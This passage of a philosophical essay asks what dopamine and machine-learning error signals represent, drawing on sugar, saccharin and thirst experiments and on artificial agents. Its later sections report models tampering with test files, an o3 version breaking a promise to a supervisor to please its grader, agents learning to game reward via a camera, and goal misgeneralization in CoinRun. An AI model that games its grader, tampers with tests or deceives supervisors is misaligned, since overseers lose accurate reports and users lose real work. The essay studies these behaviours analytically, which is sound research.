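McCutcheon, Beeler and Roitman (2012), in *Sucrose-Predictive Cues Evoke Greater Phasic Dopamine Release Than Saccharin-Predictive Cues*, separated a sweet taste in the mouth from the nutrients that usually reach the gut afterwards. They gave hungry rats pellets of sucrose, which is ordinary sugar, and pellets of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. Three seconds before each pellet, a sound and a light signalled which kind was coming. After training, they measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens with a carbon-fibre electrode.

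Six rats had trained with sucrose pellets and saccharin pellets on alternate days, so they had a good chance to notice that only the sucrose pellets nourished them. In these rats, the sucrose cue triggered more dopamine release than the saccharin cue. Six other rats had trained with both kinds in mixed order, with less than five minutes between a sucrose pellet and a saccharin pellet, which made it hard to tell which had supplied the energy. The sucrose cue still triggered more dopamine release in these rats, but the difference was smaller.

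This suggests that the response to a cue depends partly on what earlier pellets did after the rat swallowed them. The evidence is ambiguous, because the difference shrank when the response to the sucrose cue weakened, while the response to the saccharin cue stayed about the same. McCutcheon and colleagues suggest that something unpleasant about saccharin may have affected the sucrose trials. Taste probably explains some of the remaining difference, since saccharin can taste bitter. When the rats from the mixed sessions could eat up to 20 pellets of each kind, they ate an average of 19.7 sucrose pellets and 3.3 saccharin pellets.

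*Encoding of Aversion by Dopamine and the Nucleus Accumbens* describes another experiment, which kept the sugar the same but changed what followed it. Rats received sucrose solution through a tube into the mouth, and on two days five of them then got an injection that made them ill. Afterwards, sucrose made these rats' dopamine fall about as much as a bitter quinine solution did. The direction of the response therefore depended on what the taste had come to predict.

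### Energy without sweetness

Researchers have also removed the taste and kept the energy. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) used mice that lacked the cellular machinery for tasting sweetness. As Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes, these mice at first showed no preference between sucrose solution and water. After six days of alternating access to the two, they preferred the sucrose. They never developed a preference for sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Sucrose also released dopamine in their ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, but sucralose did not.

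Energy can therefore drive the dopamine system without sweetness. It may add little when sweetness is present, because ordinary mice released no more dopamine for sucrose than for sucralose. All the mice were short of food or water, so the results may not hold for well-fed animals.

Part of the route from energy to dopamine seems to run through the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that monitors the body's needs. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, two control groups of sweet-blind mice learned to favour the side of the cage where they had found sucrose, with preferences of 70 and 79 per cent. Mice without one type of hypothalamic neuron showed no preference (50 per cent).

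Tellez, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Separate Circuitries Encode the Hedonic and Nutritional Values of Sugar*, varied taste and energy independently in the same kind of test. Mice licked a spout, and each detected lick triggered a small infusion into the stomach through a tube. The drink was always sweetened with sucralose, and in one condition it also contained a bitter substance. The infusion contained sucralose, glucose, or L-glucose, a mirror-image form of glucose that the body cannot use.

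| On the tongue | In the stomach | Dopamine in the ventral striatum | Dopamine in the dorsal striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Sucralose | Rose | Did not rise |
| Sweet | Glucose | Rose | Rose |
| Sweet and bitter | Glucose | Did not rise | Rose |
| Sweet | L-glucose | Rose | Did not rise |

Dopamine tracked taste in the ventral striatum and usable energy in the dorsal striatum. These measurements used microdialysis, which collects fluid from the brain over minutes, so they can't show whether single dopamine bursts differ between the two regions in the same way.

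Damage to the two regions also affected later choices differently. Ordinary mice came to prefer the bitter drink over a sweet one after the bitter drink had brought glucose into the stomach. Mice that had lost the dopamine-excited cells in their dorsal striatum kept choosing the sweet drink, which supplied no energy. Mice with the same damage in the ventral striatum switched to the bitter drink, as ordinary mice did.

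### Water in the mouth and water in the blood

Researchers can observe more of the causal chain in thirst, because the benefit of water is easy to measure in the blood. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from individual dopamine neurons in mice that had gone without water overnight and then drank for five minutes. In these recordings, 22 per cent of the neurons became active while the mice licked, and 39 per cent did so about ten minutes after the start of drinking, when the bottle was gone.

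The late response depended on rehydration. When mice drank salty water that would dehydrate them, dopamine neurons responded during drinking but showed no late rise. When water went into the stomach through a tube, the late rise came without any drinking. Injecting water into the abdomen activated many of the same neurons, and injecting concentrated salt inhibited them. Drugs that lowered blood volume or blood pressure had much smaller effects. The late response therefore seems to track how concentrated the blood is.

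Grove and colleagues also found that mice learn from the late activity. Each lick of one flavoured drink sent water into the stomach, and each lick of another sent the same volume of saline. After three sessions with each, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that came with water. In another version of the experiment, the mice had only ten minutes to drink, and the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons for the next 50 minutes. These mice learned no preference, although their neurons had worked normally while they tasted the drink.

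An earlier study, *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* (Augustine and colleagues, 2019), seems to conflict with this. It found that drinking released dopamine in thirsty animals but that reducing thirst did not. According to The Scientist's *Why does drinking water feel so rewarding when one is parched*, the team saw no release when they put water into the gut. Where dopamine was measured may explain the difference. Grove and colleagues measured it at seven sites and found that water in the gut released it at several of them, but not in the nucleus accumbens.

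### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for reward that starts from the far end of the chain. The body's condition is a list H of quantities such as blood sugar and temperature, and each quantity hᵢ has an ideal level hᵢ*, its set point. The animal's *drive* is its distance from those set points:

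D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive grows with the distance. If an outcome changes the body's condition by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that n is 4, m is 2 and the animal has only one need, so that drive is the square of the deficit. A pellet that cuts the deficit from 4 to 3 lowers drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. If the deficit starts at 2, the same pellet lowers drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier animal, as experiments on how hard animals will work for food confirm.

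This definition avoids one kind of circularity. If reward is whatever animals seek, it can't explain why they seek it, but researchers can measure a body's distance from its set points without observing what the animal pursues. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as the discount factor γ is below 1, the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set points.

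The result connects with shaping. Write H′ for the body's condition after the outcome, and let the function Φ be the drive D. Adding the shaping term γD(H′) − D(H) to the reward gives:

r* = D(H) − D(H′) + γD(H′) − D(H) = −(1 − γ)D(H′)

A learner with this reward gets nothing for an improvement and receives a small penalty for whatever imbalance remains. If its estimates start out lower by D, its prediction errors are identical to those of Keramati and Gutkin's learner. So even if we knew that dopamine concerned bodily balance, we could not tell from the errors whether r stands for progress towards balance or the remaining distance from it. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears, and every route between two bodily conditions, including one that nearly kills the animal, yields the same total reward.

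The formula also has to account for the early burst. Drive doesn't fall until the body has absorbed the food, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that taste and smell supply an estimate of K, written K̂, and that the brain computes its reward from this estimate:

r̂ = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

If saccharin tastes like a pellet that would cut the deficit from 4 to 3, the estimate r̂ is 7, but the actual reduction in drive is 0. Keramati and Gutkin therefore attribute an animal's appetite for saccharin to an overestimate. Their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

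They also use the estimate to explain an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key when it delivered water to the mouth, but not when it delivered water through a tube into the stomach. When the animals stopped, however, depended only on the total amount of water, whichever way it arrived. Grove and colleagues' mice did learn from water in the stomach, but they could associate its delayed effect with a flavour.

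### Neander on near and far causes

Neander adds a clause to her theory to deal with causal chains, in which a mechanism responds to a far cause by way of a near one. The mechanism represents the far cause if selection favoured the response to the near cause as a means of responding to the far one, and not the other way round. A frog's visual system responds to a small shadow on the retina as a means of responding to a small dark object in front of the frog, so its signal represents the object, not the shadow.

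Taste seems to be related to nutrition in the same way, since animals presumably evolved a liking for sweetness because sweet foods nourished them. But the clause concerns what a mechanism responds to, and a mechanism can respond only to something that has already happened. The fly reflects light before the frog's cell fires, whereas sugar enters the blood after the dopamine neuron fires. The clause therefore implies that an early burst represents the juice on the tongue, rather than the activity of the taste receptors or later events in the gut or blood.

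Sugar is already rich in energy while it is on the tongue, but its energy doesn't trigger the taste receptors, which also respond to saccharin. Since Neander requires the content to be a property that causes the response, "sweet" qualifies and "rich in energy" does not. Through learning, the energy in earlier pellets had probably affected the size of later bursts in McCutcheon and colleagues' rats, so past energy was among the causes of those bursts, but the energy in the pellet that the cue signalled was not.

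### Millikan and Shea on what made the response useful

Millikan's rule places the content further down the causal chain, at nourishment, because learning from sweetness helped ancestral animals only when nourishment followed. A dopamine burst in response to saccharin, which provides no nourishment, is therefore a misrepresentation, even in an animal whose tongue and brain are working perfectly.

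It is less clear where along the causal chain the content stops under Millikan's rule. If the burst varies with need, "more juice than estimated" is a poor candidate, because the same juice does more good for a thirsty animal than for one that has just drunk its fill. Grove and colleagues found that the late response to water was smaller in mice that had not gone thirsty, and *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) concerns a similar effect of hunger on the response to cues. Since Millikan's contents have to vary with the signal, "did more to restore the body's balance than estimated" seems to fit better. Survival lies too far along the chain, because it also depends on predators and disease, which don't vary regularly with the size of the burst.

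Shea's theory also suggests that the content concerns energy rather than sweetness. If the animal's task is to stay nourished, a correlation between bursts and sweetness explains its success only because sweet things usually contain energy, so the role of sweetness is mediated. His practical test supports the same conclusion. A rat surrounded by saccharin would gain nothing if its bursts tracked sweetness more exactly, but it would stop wasting effort if they tracked energy more exactly.

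Shea describes content as linking neural activity to "distal features" of an agent's surroundings that the agent reacts to and then acts on. Energy-rich food fits this description better than a change in the blood, so the content he assigns may lie one link earlier in the causal chain than Millikan's. He also prefers different contents for different vehicles, so activity in the taste nerve can mean "sweet" while the reward signal computed from it means "nourishing".

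### Whether a burst for saccharin is an error

Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever, tastes saccharin for the first time, and its dopamine neurons fire a burst. The theories disagree about whether the burst misrepresents anything.

| Theory | Likely content of the burst | Saccharin |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Sweeter than estimated | Correct |
| Millikan | Did more to restore the body's balance than estimated | Error |
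| Shea, if the task is to stay nourished | More nourishing than estimated | Error |
| Shea, if feedback from saccharin has itself set the task | More of what the pressing is for than estimated | Correct |

The last row applies only once the rat has kept pressing for saccharin and the pressing has acquired a function of its own. The same difficulty arose for the monkey with the electrode.

Under the interpretations that make the burst an error, the subtraction may still be correct. If the old estimate is 0 and the taste produces a reward input of 7, then δ should be 7. The error begins with the taste, which indicated more nourishment than there was, and carries over into δ. If δ means only that one internal estimate exceeded another, even this burst is correct and only the reward input is wrong.

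The dispute depends partly on whether sweetness enters the formula as r or as part of V(s′). If sweetness is only a learned cue for energy, it works like the light that precedes juice, and the burst it triggers should fade when no energy follows. If sweetness is itself a reward, unexpected sweetness should keep triggering the burst however often it comes without energy.

The evidence suggests a mixture of taste and nutrition. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao, 2012) found that taste alone was enough to make animals prefer and consume a sweetener, but that it reinforced behaviour much less without nutrition. Dopamine release for saccharin fell greatly once the animals had experienced it, while release for sucrose did not. However, McCutcheon and colleagues' rats still showed a sharp rise in dopamine at the saccharin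 cue after five sessions of 30 saccharin pellets each.

Thirst provides a parallel. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) let animals drink water that their bodies never absorbed. Neurons that promote thirst fell quiet at once and stayed quiet for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount the animals drank. The effect faded with repeated sham drinking, and experiments with salty water showed that learning could also work in the other direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relief is "a learned prediction of future bodily state". These are not dopamine neurons, but the results show that the strength of a signal from the mouth can depend on what happens later in the body.

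If the brain weakens its response to a taste when no nourishment follows, it is treating nourishment as the standard for that response. This is a good reason to prefer Millikan's or Shea's verdict for the part of the response that fades. Neander could reply that the correction changes future responses to sweetness without making earlier ones false. The part that survives long experience of saccharin supports her more, although an inborn estimate that never changed would produce the same lasting response as a reward.

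### Separate signals for separate links

Dopamine responds to taste, to nutrients in the gut and to changes in the blood. In Grove and colleagues' recordings, a neuron's response while the mouse licked did not correlate with its response afterwards, and its response to water in the stomach did not correlate with its response to liquid food there. Liquid food activated 10 per cent of the neurons during the infusion and a separate 13 per cent after it. These findings count against giving dopamine a single vague content, such as "something good for the body", to cover all these responses.

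The dopamine also went to different places. The taste of food or water released it in many regions, including the nucleus accumbens. Food in the gut released it mainly in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about flavours. After the body absorbed water, dopamine rose for tens of minutes in the area around the dopamine neurons. On a consumer-based theory, signals that reach different circuits at different times can have different contents.

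A vague content would also leave out how the brain uses the differences between dopamine signals in different regions. When a mouse licked the bitter drink and glucose entered its stomach, dopamine rose in the dorsal striatum but not in the ventral striatum. If both signals meant "something good for the body", one of them would have been wrong about the drink. Both were right if the ventral signal concerns taste and the dorsal signal concerns energy, and the difference between them lets a hungry mouse learn to put up with a bad taste to get energy.

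Researchers don't yet agree on which brain region receives which signal. Tellez and colleagues found that glucose in the gut raised dopamine in the dorsal striatum, but Grove and colleagues saw no such rise there with liquid food. The two groups used different foods and methods of measuring dopamine. Their results support a division between taste and nutrition more firmly than they support any particular account of which regions receive each signal.

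Separating the signals makes the late one much easier to interpret. Neurons that track blood concentration respond to nearly the same thing that makes drinking useful, so rehydration is the content under both Neander's rule and Millikan's. The distality problem is hardest when a signal comes long before the benefit, but the late signal and its benefit are almost simultaneous.

The late signal is less clearly a prediction error. A mouse that drinks water tastes it, which warns the mouse that rehydration is coming. A mouse that receives water through a tube gets no such warning. If the late neurons signalled an error, they should respond less after drinking. Grove and colleagues found that about as many neurons responded in both cases, and about as strongly. The late signal may therefore represent rehydration itself, which some other circuit uses as the reward when computing an error.

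The content of the early signal is still open to dispute. For example, a mouse that has never tasted salty water drinks it readily, and some of its dopamine neurons respond during drinking as they would to fresh water. These responses are correct on Neander's rule if they represent a fluid in the mouth, but wrong on Millikan's, because the drink will leave the mouse thirstier. Ten minutes later, the late neurons show no rise in activity, which is correct on either rule.

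## What fixes content in agents that are given a reward

In an artificial agent, as in an animal, reward arrives through a chain of events, and δ could be about any link in it. Working out what δ is about should be easier for an artificial agent, because engineers choose its reward, write the program that calculates it and can usually explain what they wanted. For animals, researchers have to reconstruct what an evolved taste, such as the taste for sugar, was for.

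Suppose engineers want a robot to keep a room clean. A camera photographs the floor, and a program counts the specks of dust. If the count has fallen since the last picture, the program writes a 1 into the robot's memory as the reward r. Otherwise it writes a 0. The robot makes a sweep for which its estimate was 0, the program writes a 1, and the trial ends, so δ is +1. This value of δ could mean that the number in memory was higher than estimated, that the count fell more than estimated, that more dust left the floor than estimated, or that the room became cleaner in the way the engineers wanted.

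These four usually go together, but some events separate them:

| Event | Number is 1 | Count fell | Dust left the floor | Room is cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sweeps the dust into its bin | True | True | True | True |
| Robot blows the dust onto the shelves | True | True | True | False |
| Glare on the lens hides the dust | True | True | False | False |
| A memory fault changes a 0 to a 1 | True | False | False | False |

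In every row δ is +1, and the robot becomes more likely to repeat what it did. If δ is about the number, it is correct in all four rows, and only a subtraction error could make it wrong. If δ is about a cleaner room, it is wrong in three of them. Which of these δ is about might depend on what the designers intended, what happened during training, or what the learning rule does with the signal.

### What the designers intended

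On Shea's theory, deliberate design can give a system its task function. The engineers wrote the reward program to get a clean room, so a δ of +1 is false when the dust lands on the shelves. This standard exists before the robot learns anything, and learning can't change it. The memory fault is therefore clearly an error, whereas it was hard to say why a burst from an electrode was one.

The designers' intentions may be less definite than they seem. One engineer might want less dust because someone has an allergy, while another wants a floor that looks good in a demonstration. The engineers probably didn't write the learning rule. Its inventors meant it to work with any reward number, whether from a game or a robot, so their intentions support only the content "more return than estimated". Any more specific content, such as content about dust, has to come from the intentions of the people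 who wrote the reward program.

The engineers' intentions can also fail to explain what the agent does. Suppose an engineer reverses a sign by mistake, so that r is 1 when the count of specks rises. The robot empties its bin onto the floor, gets a δ of +1 and gradually gets better at spreading dust. If δ means "cleaner than estimated", its positive signals are nearly all false. That explains why the robot fails by the engineers' standard, but not why it steadily improves at spreading dust. Reading δ as "the count rose more than estimated" explains the improvement.

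### What happened during training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) takes the idea that learning, like natural selection, can create functions and applies it to machine learning. If a combination of weights in a neural network persists because it led to good feedback, its function is to produce the effect that made it persist.

Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It received the pixels on the screen as input and the game score as its reward. Training with prediction errors selects moves for the points they earn, both immediately and later, so Butlin thinks the whole system has the goal of getting more reward over the course of a game. An image classifier has no goal in this sense, because its training supplies the correct label for each picture and its answers don't affect which picture comes next.

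One could extend Butlin's account, which isn't about representation, to δ by taking the signal to be about whatever effect made the agent's habits persist. But for the robot, this doesn't pick out a single link in the causal chain. Sweeping persisted because it raised the number, and it raised the number by removing dust and lowering the count. All three effects are part of the habit's history, just as richer blood and better pasture were both part of the history of the antelope's gene.

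Faults during training favour the nearer links. If glare hides the dust every afternoon, the robot may learn to park in the sun. The removal of dust explains why the robot sweeps but not why it parks there, while the falling count explains both. The number explains even more, because no habit persists without it. If the best explanation of the agent's habits determined content, δ would always be about the number, and the memory fault would never count as an error. The same circularity arose with the monkey and the electrode.

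Butlin also points out that in all real cases, learning is itself a product of natural selection or design, so a method of learning has a function of its own. This offers a way to resolve the indeterminacy, because that function traces back to food and survival for a monkey and to the engineers for the robot.

The content of δ can't depend on whether the learner is an agent with goals, at least in Butlin's sense. Butlin thinks a program that only learns which of several levers gives the most reward is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Shea's simplified learner is a program of this kind, and we still need to explain what its δ represents.

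### What the learning rule does with the signal

In a program, the consumer of the signal is a line of code, V ← V + αδ. Papineau's restriction to the most immediate end suggests that this line's purpose is to make the estimates match the rewards the program receives. Raising an estimate serves that purpose whenever the reward number exceeded the estimate. The code works the same way whether the number comes from a camera, a game or a fault. The signal's use therefore supports reading it as a comparison between an outcome and an estimate, but use alone doesn't extend the content beyond the number to whatever produced it.

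*Can machines have desires?* starts from Schroeder's view that rewards are tied to the production of a learning signal. Tan argues there that an *actor-critic* system, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates value, can represent things as rewards on a plausible teleosemantic theory. If Schroeder's view applies to machines, we should look at which representation drives learning. In the robot, that is a count of specks in a picture. The count arguably represents dust, but nothing in the machine represents a clean room as such. If the engineers instead calculated r with a network that recognises tidy, dust-free rooms, "cleaner than estimated" would be a better candidate for the error signal's content.

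The most plausible answer is that use and design together fix the content. The learning rule's use of δ makes it a comparison with an estimate, and the design of the reward program determines what is compared. This answer works as long as the reward program does roughly what its designers intended. The program with the reversed sign does not, and "cleaner than estimated" and "dustier than estimated" each describe something about the robot that the other leaves out.

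### How engineering differs from evolution

The dopamine system evolved in animals that lived with the consequences of what they learned through it, so nourishment, which comes later in the causal chain than taste, helped shape the system's response to taste. But a dusty room doesn't change the robot's reward program unless an engineer notices the dust and rewrites the program.

Some engineering comes closer to natural selection. Engineers might try ten reward programs and keep the one whose robot leaves the cleanest room. That program is in use because it led to a clean room, so its selection history supports the same content as the engineers' intentions. If they instead keep the program whose robot collects the most reward, they have selected for high reward values, and only their intentions connect δ to cleanliness.

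Intentions can also change much faster than evolutionary history. Suppose a second team takes over the robot and its code to test how well the camera counts specks, and doesn't care about the room. If the current users' intentions determine content, the meaning of δ changes with the takeover, although nothing in the machine has changed. If the original design or the training history determines it, the meaning stays the same. This problem doesn't arise for monkeys, because nobody can change what natural selection favoured their dopamine neurons for.

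### The box and the camera

An agent that tries to learn from experience what its reward depends on faces a similar ambiguity. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal. They find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent could conclude that sending the reward is what satisfies them, and no observation can refute this.

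Cohen and Hutter illustrate the problem in an article published by The Decoder. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the camera's reading as its reward. Suppose the box shows 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 on three days, and the camera reads the same numbers. "Reward is what the box shows" and "reward is what the camera reads" both fit these data perfectly, and both will keep fitting as long as the camera reads the display correctly.

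A piece of paper between the box and the camera could make the number the camera reads differ from the number the box shows. Suppose the box shows 0.4, the paper has a 1 written on it, and the agent's estimate is 0.5. The reward depends on the camera's reading, so it is 1 and δ is +0.5. If the reward depended on the box's number instead, δ would be −0.1. Whether the outcome is better or worse than estimated therefore depends on which number is the standard.

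This test could not have favoured the box, because the reward always passes through the camera. The test shows what the reward *depends on*, which may differ from what it is *about*. A thermometer's reading depends on the height of its mercury, but it is about the temperature. If the people who set up the box wanted the reward to indicate how good the world is, they can call the reward of 1 a mistake. Similarly, a frog's signal may mean "food" even if the frog can't tell a pellet from a fly.

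In this case, giving the agent more data or better reasoning can't make its reward be about the box, since all its evidence about reward comes through the camera. If the content does include the box, or the state of the world, something like design or selection must be the reason.

### Coins, walls and moving right

The content of δ is separate from what the trained agent ends up valuing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the two can differ. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

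The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward program had worked as intended throughout training, so the designers' intentions, the use of the signal and its causes all connect δ to coins. Yet the agents learned to go right, which had always led to the coin.

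Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the agent separately. They gave the critic, which estimates value, 950 images from different stages of the game. Although the agent had been rewarded for getting coins, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor, which chooses the moves, kept moving right through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

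The critic's estimates may have been about walls, or the wall may have been a cue for reward, like the light that precedes juice. On the second reading, the estimate meant that a lot of reward was coming, and it was false whenever the coin was somewhere else. If training had continued, the missing reward would have produced negative errors and gradually lowered the estimate. The error signal could therefore be about reward from coins even though the estimate it corrected depended on walls.

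Butlin's account also distinguishes the function of the agents' behaviour from what the agents steer towards. Moving right persisted in training because it got the agents coins, so its function is to get coins. An agent that runs past a coin is doing what it learned to do, but its behaviour fails to perform that function.

Changing the training levels can change what the agent values without changing the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

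How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether the coin is its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end still got 59.13 per cent of randomly placed coins. A baseline agent got 55.50 per cent, so the first agent had mostly run into the coins on its way.

### Siding with the grader

A trained agent might instead come to value something closer to the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in language models. The models' training used a *grader*, an automated process that scores their outputs. When the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to satisfy those people.

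To separate the two, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader rewards. If the same information had been in each task's instructions, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models inferred what the others wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style of code, and inferred that the leadership wanted the same style. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on documents in which the parties' wishes conflicted, and swapped those wishes between the copies. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single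 ones, while the other would learn the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the models are following the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the training had not changed it deeply enough.

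They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more strongly favored the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between two of these other parties. A general increase in obedience to any authority would not produce this pattern.

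Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task done and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
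| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar difference appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports. Models that had learned to cheat also followed the grader more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing software tests, and both learned to tamper with the test files. In a coding-style test, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

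The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between several links of the chain. A model that does what it believes the grader rewards might care about passing the tests, the grader's verdict or the number that follows. It might also want a high score only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers wanting a high score either for its own sake or as a means.

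We can't infer from these results that the training signal was about the grader's approval. The early and late versions came from the same run. If the signal had the same content throughout, the model's values changed even though that content did not. A signal about good work for users could have produced a model that pursues the grader's verdict, just as a signal about coins produced agents that run to the right.

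### Scores that need no stored prediction

A critic for a language model is expensive. As *PVPO* (2025) explains, it is typically as large as the model that it evaluates, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, does without one. The model writes several answers to the same question, the grader gives each a reward, and the program compares each reward r with the average for the group:

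score = (r − group average) / spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) calculates it by averaging the squared differences from the group average and taking the square root. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the spread is also 0.5. The scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

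The next table compares these scores with the difference r − V for a critic that has learned an estimate of 0.9.

| Rewards in the group | Group score for a reward of 1 | Group score for a reward of 0 | r − V for a reward of 1 | r − V for a reward of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.1 | −0.9 |

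The critic makes its estimate before the model answers, and the estimate can be wrong. If the model gets the question right half the time, 0.9 is too high by 0.4. The program calculates the group average only after the rewards are given, and it doesn't need to store the average for the next question. As a summary of how these four answers did, the average can be wrong only if the program miscalculates it. The simplest content for a score of +1 is therefore "this answer's reward was one spread above its group's average". Shea's argument for metarepresentation doesn't apply to this content, because it doesn't refer to a stored estimate.

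The comparison between the answers is enough to explain which ones become more likely, even if the average is also an estimate of how well the model usually does on the question. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) calls the average a "locally estimated baseline". If the model usually succeeds nine times in ten, an average of 0.5 is a poor estimate, but the update still favours the two successful answers over the two failures, and would do so whatever the usual rate was. A more accurate average would make training less noisy.

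This also allows a kind of content that failed for the monkey, "more than this lever usually pays". It failed because the monkey's signal has to correct a stored estimate, whereas GRPO adjusts the choices directly by comparing each one with the alternatives. If a learner presses two levers equally often, and one pays one drop and the other pays two, the average is 1.5 and the differences are −0.5 and +0.5. The learner shifts towards the better lever without storing an estimate for either. "More than this learner usually gets here" is a fact about the world, and it is enough for this kind of learning.

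Dividing by the spread removes the unit of reward. If the grader gave 13 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, the average would be 8, the spread would be 5, and the scores would still be +1 and −1. Unlike δ, the scores stay the same if every reward doubles. A group score can therefore represent only an answer's position in its group, not an amount of reward.

The score also covers a whole answer. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out that GRPO applies the same score to every step of an episode, whereas a learned critic can help assign credit to particular steps. If a long answer contains a clever step and a blunder but ends well, the words in both get the same positive score. If that score meant "this step was better than usual", it would be false of the blunder, so it is better read as describing the whole answer.

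Removing the critic does not resolve the ambiguity about the reward. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, but the last answer got its 1 by tampering with the tests. If the scores are about the grader's numbers, all four are correct. If they are about solving the task, the true outcomes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the scores should have been +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. In that case all four scores are wrong, including the score of the answer that solved the task.

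## Error signals that arise inside trained networks

The cleaning robot's engineers chose its reward and could explain what they wanted, which helped settle what its δ was about. Neural networks also contain signals that no engineer planned. Engineers choose a network's layout and a measure of success, and training then adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, until the network scores well. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank customer, Lucie, who gets a credit score of 550 from such a network. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

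On a function-based theory, the bank may be wrong. Training can give an inner signal a selection history, since some weights persist because of the results they produce. The network must also use the signal in a way that explains the network's success. But if two contents fit both the history and the use, the designers' intentions can't determine which is correct, because the designers had none about that signal.

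### Surprise as a rival to the error reading

In a network that learns to predict, an inner signal might represent surprise. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If it assigned probability p to the token that came next, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. The table compares surprise with the other candidates when the only possible reward is 1 and γ is 1.

| Event | Reward | Expected return, counting reward just arriving | δ | Surprise |
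|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward arrives when its probability was 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.15 bits |
| Reward arrives when its probability was 0.1 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 | 3.3 bits |
| Reward fails to arrive when its probability was 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 3.3 bits |
| A coin toss leads to a room with a certain reward instead of an empty room | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 bit |

An unlikely reward and an equally unlikely disappointment are equally surprising, but δ is positive for the reward and negative for the disappointment. In other rows, δ differs from reward and value, as in the cases with the light and the juice. An experiment needs events of all these kinds to show that a signal tracks change in expected return.

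### A second learner in a network's activity

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and so carries information from one step to the next. The network chose between two levers whose chances of giving a reward changed with every new game. It received its last action and last reward as inputs and produced an action and an estimate of value. Training used a standard prediction error to adjust the network's weights.

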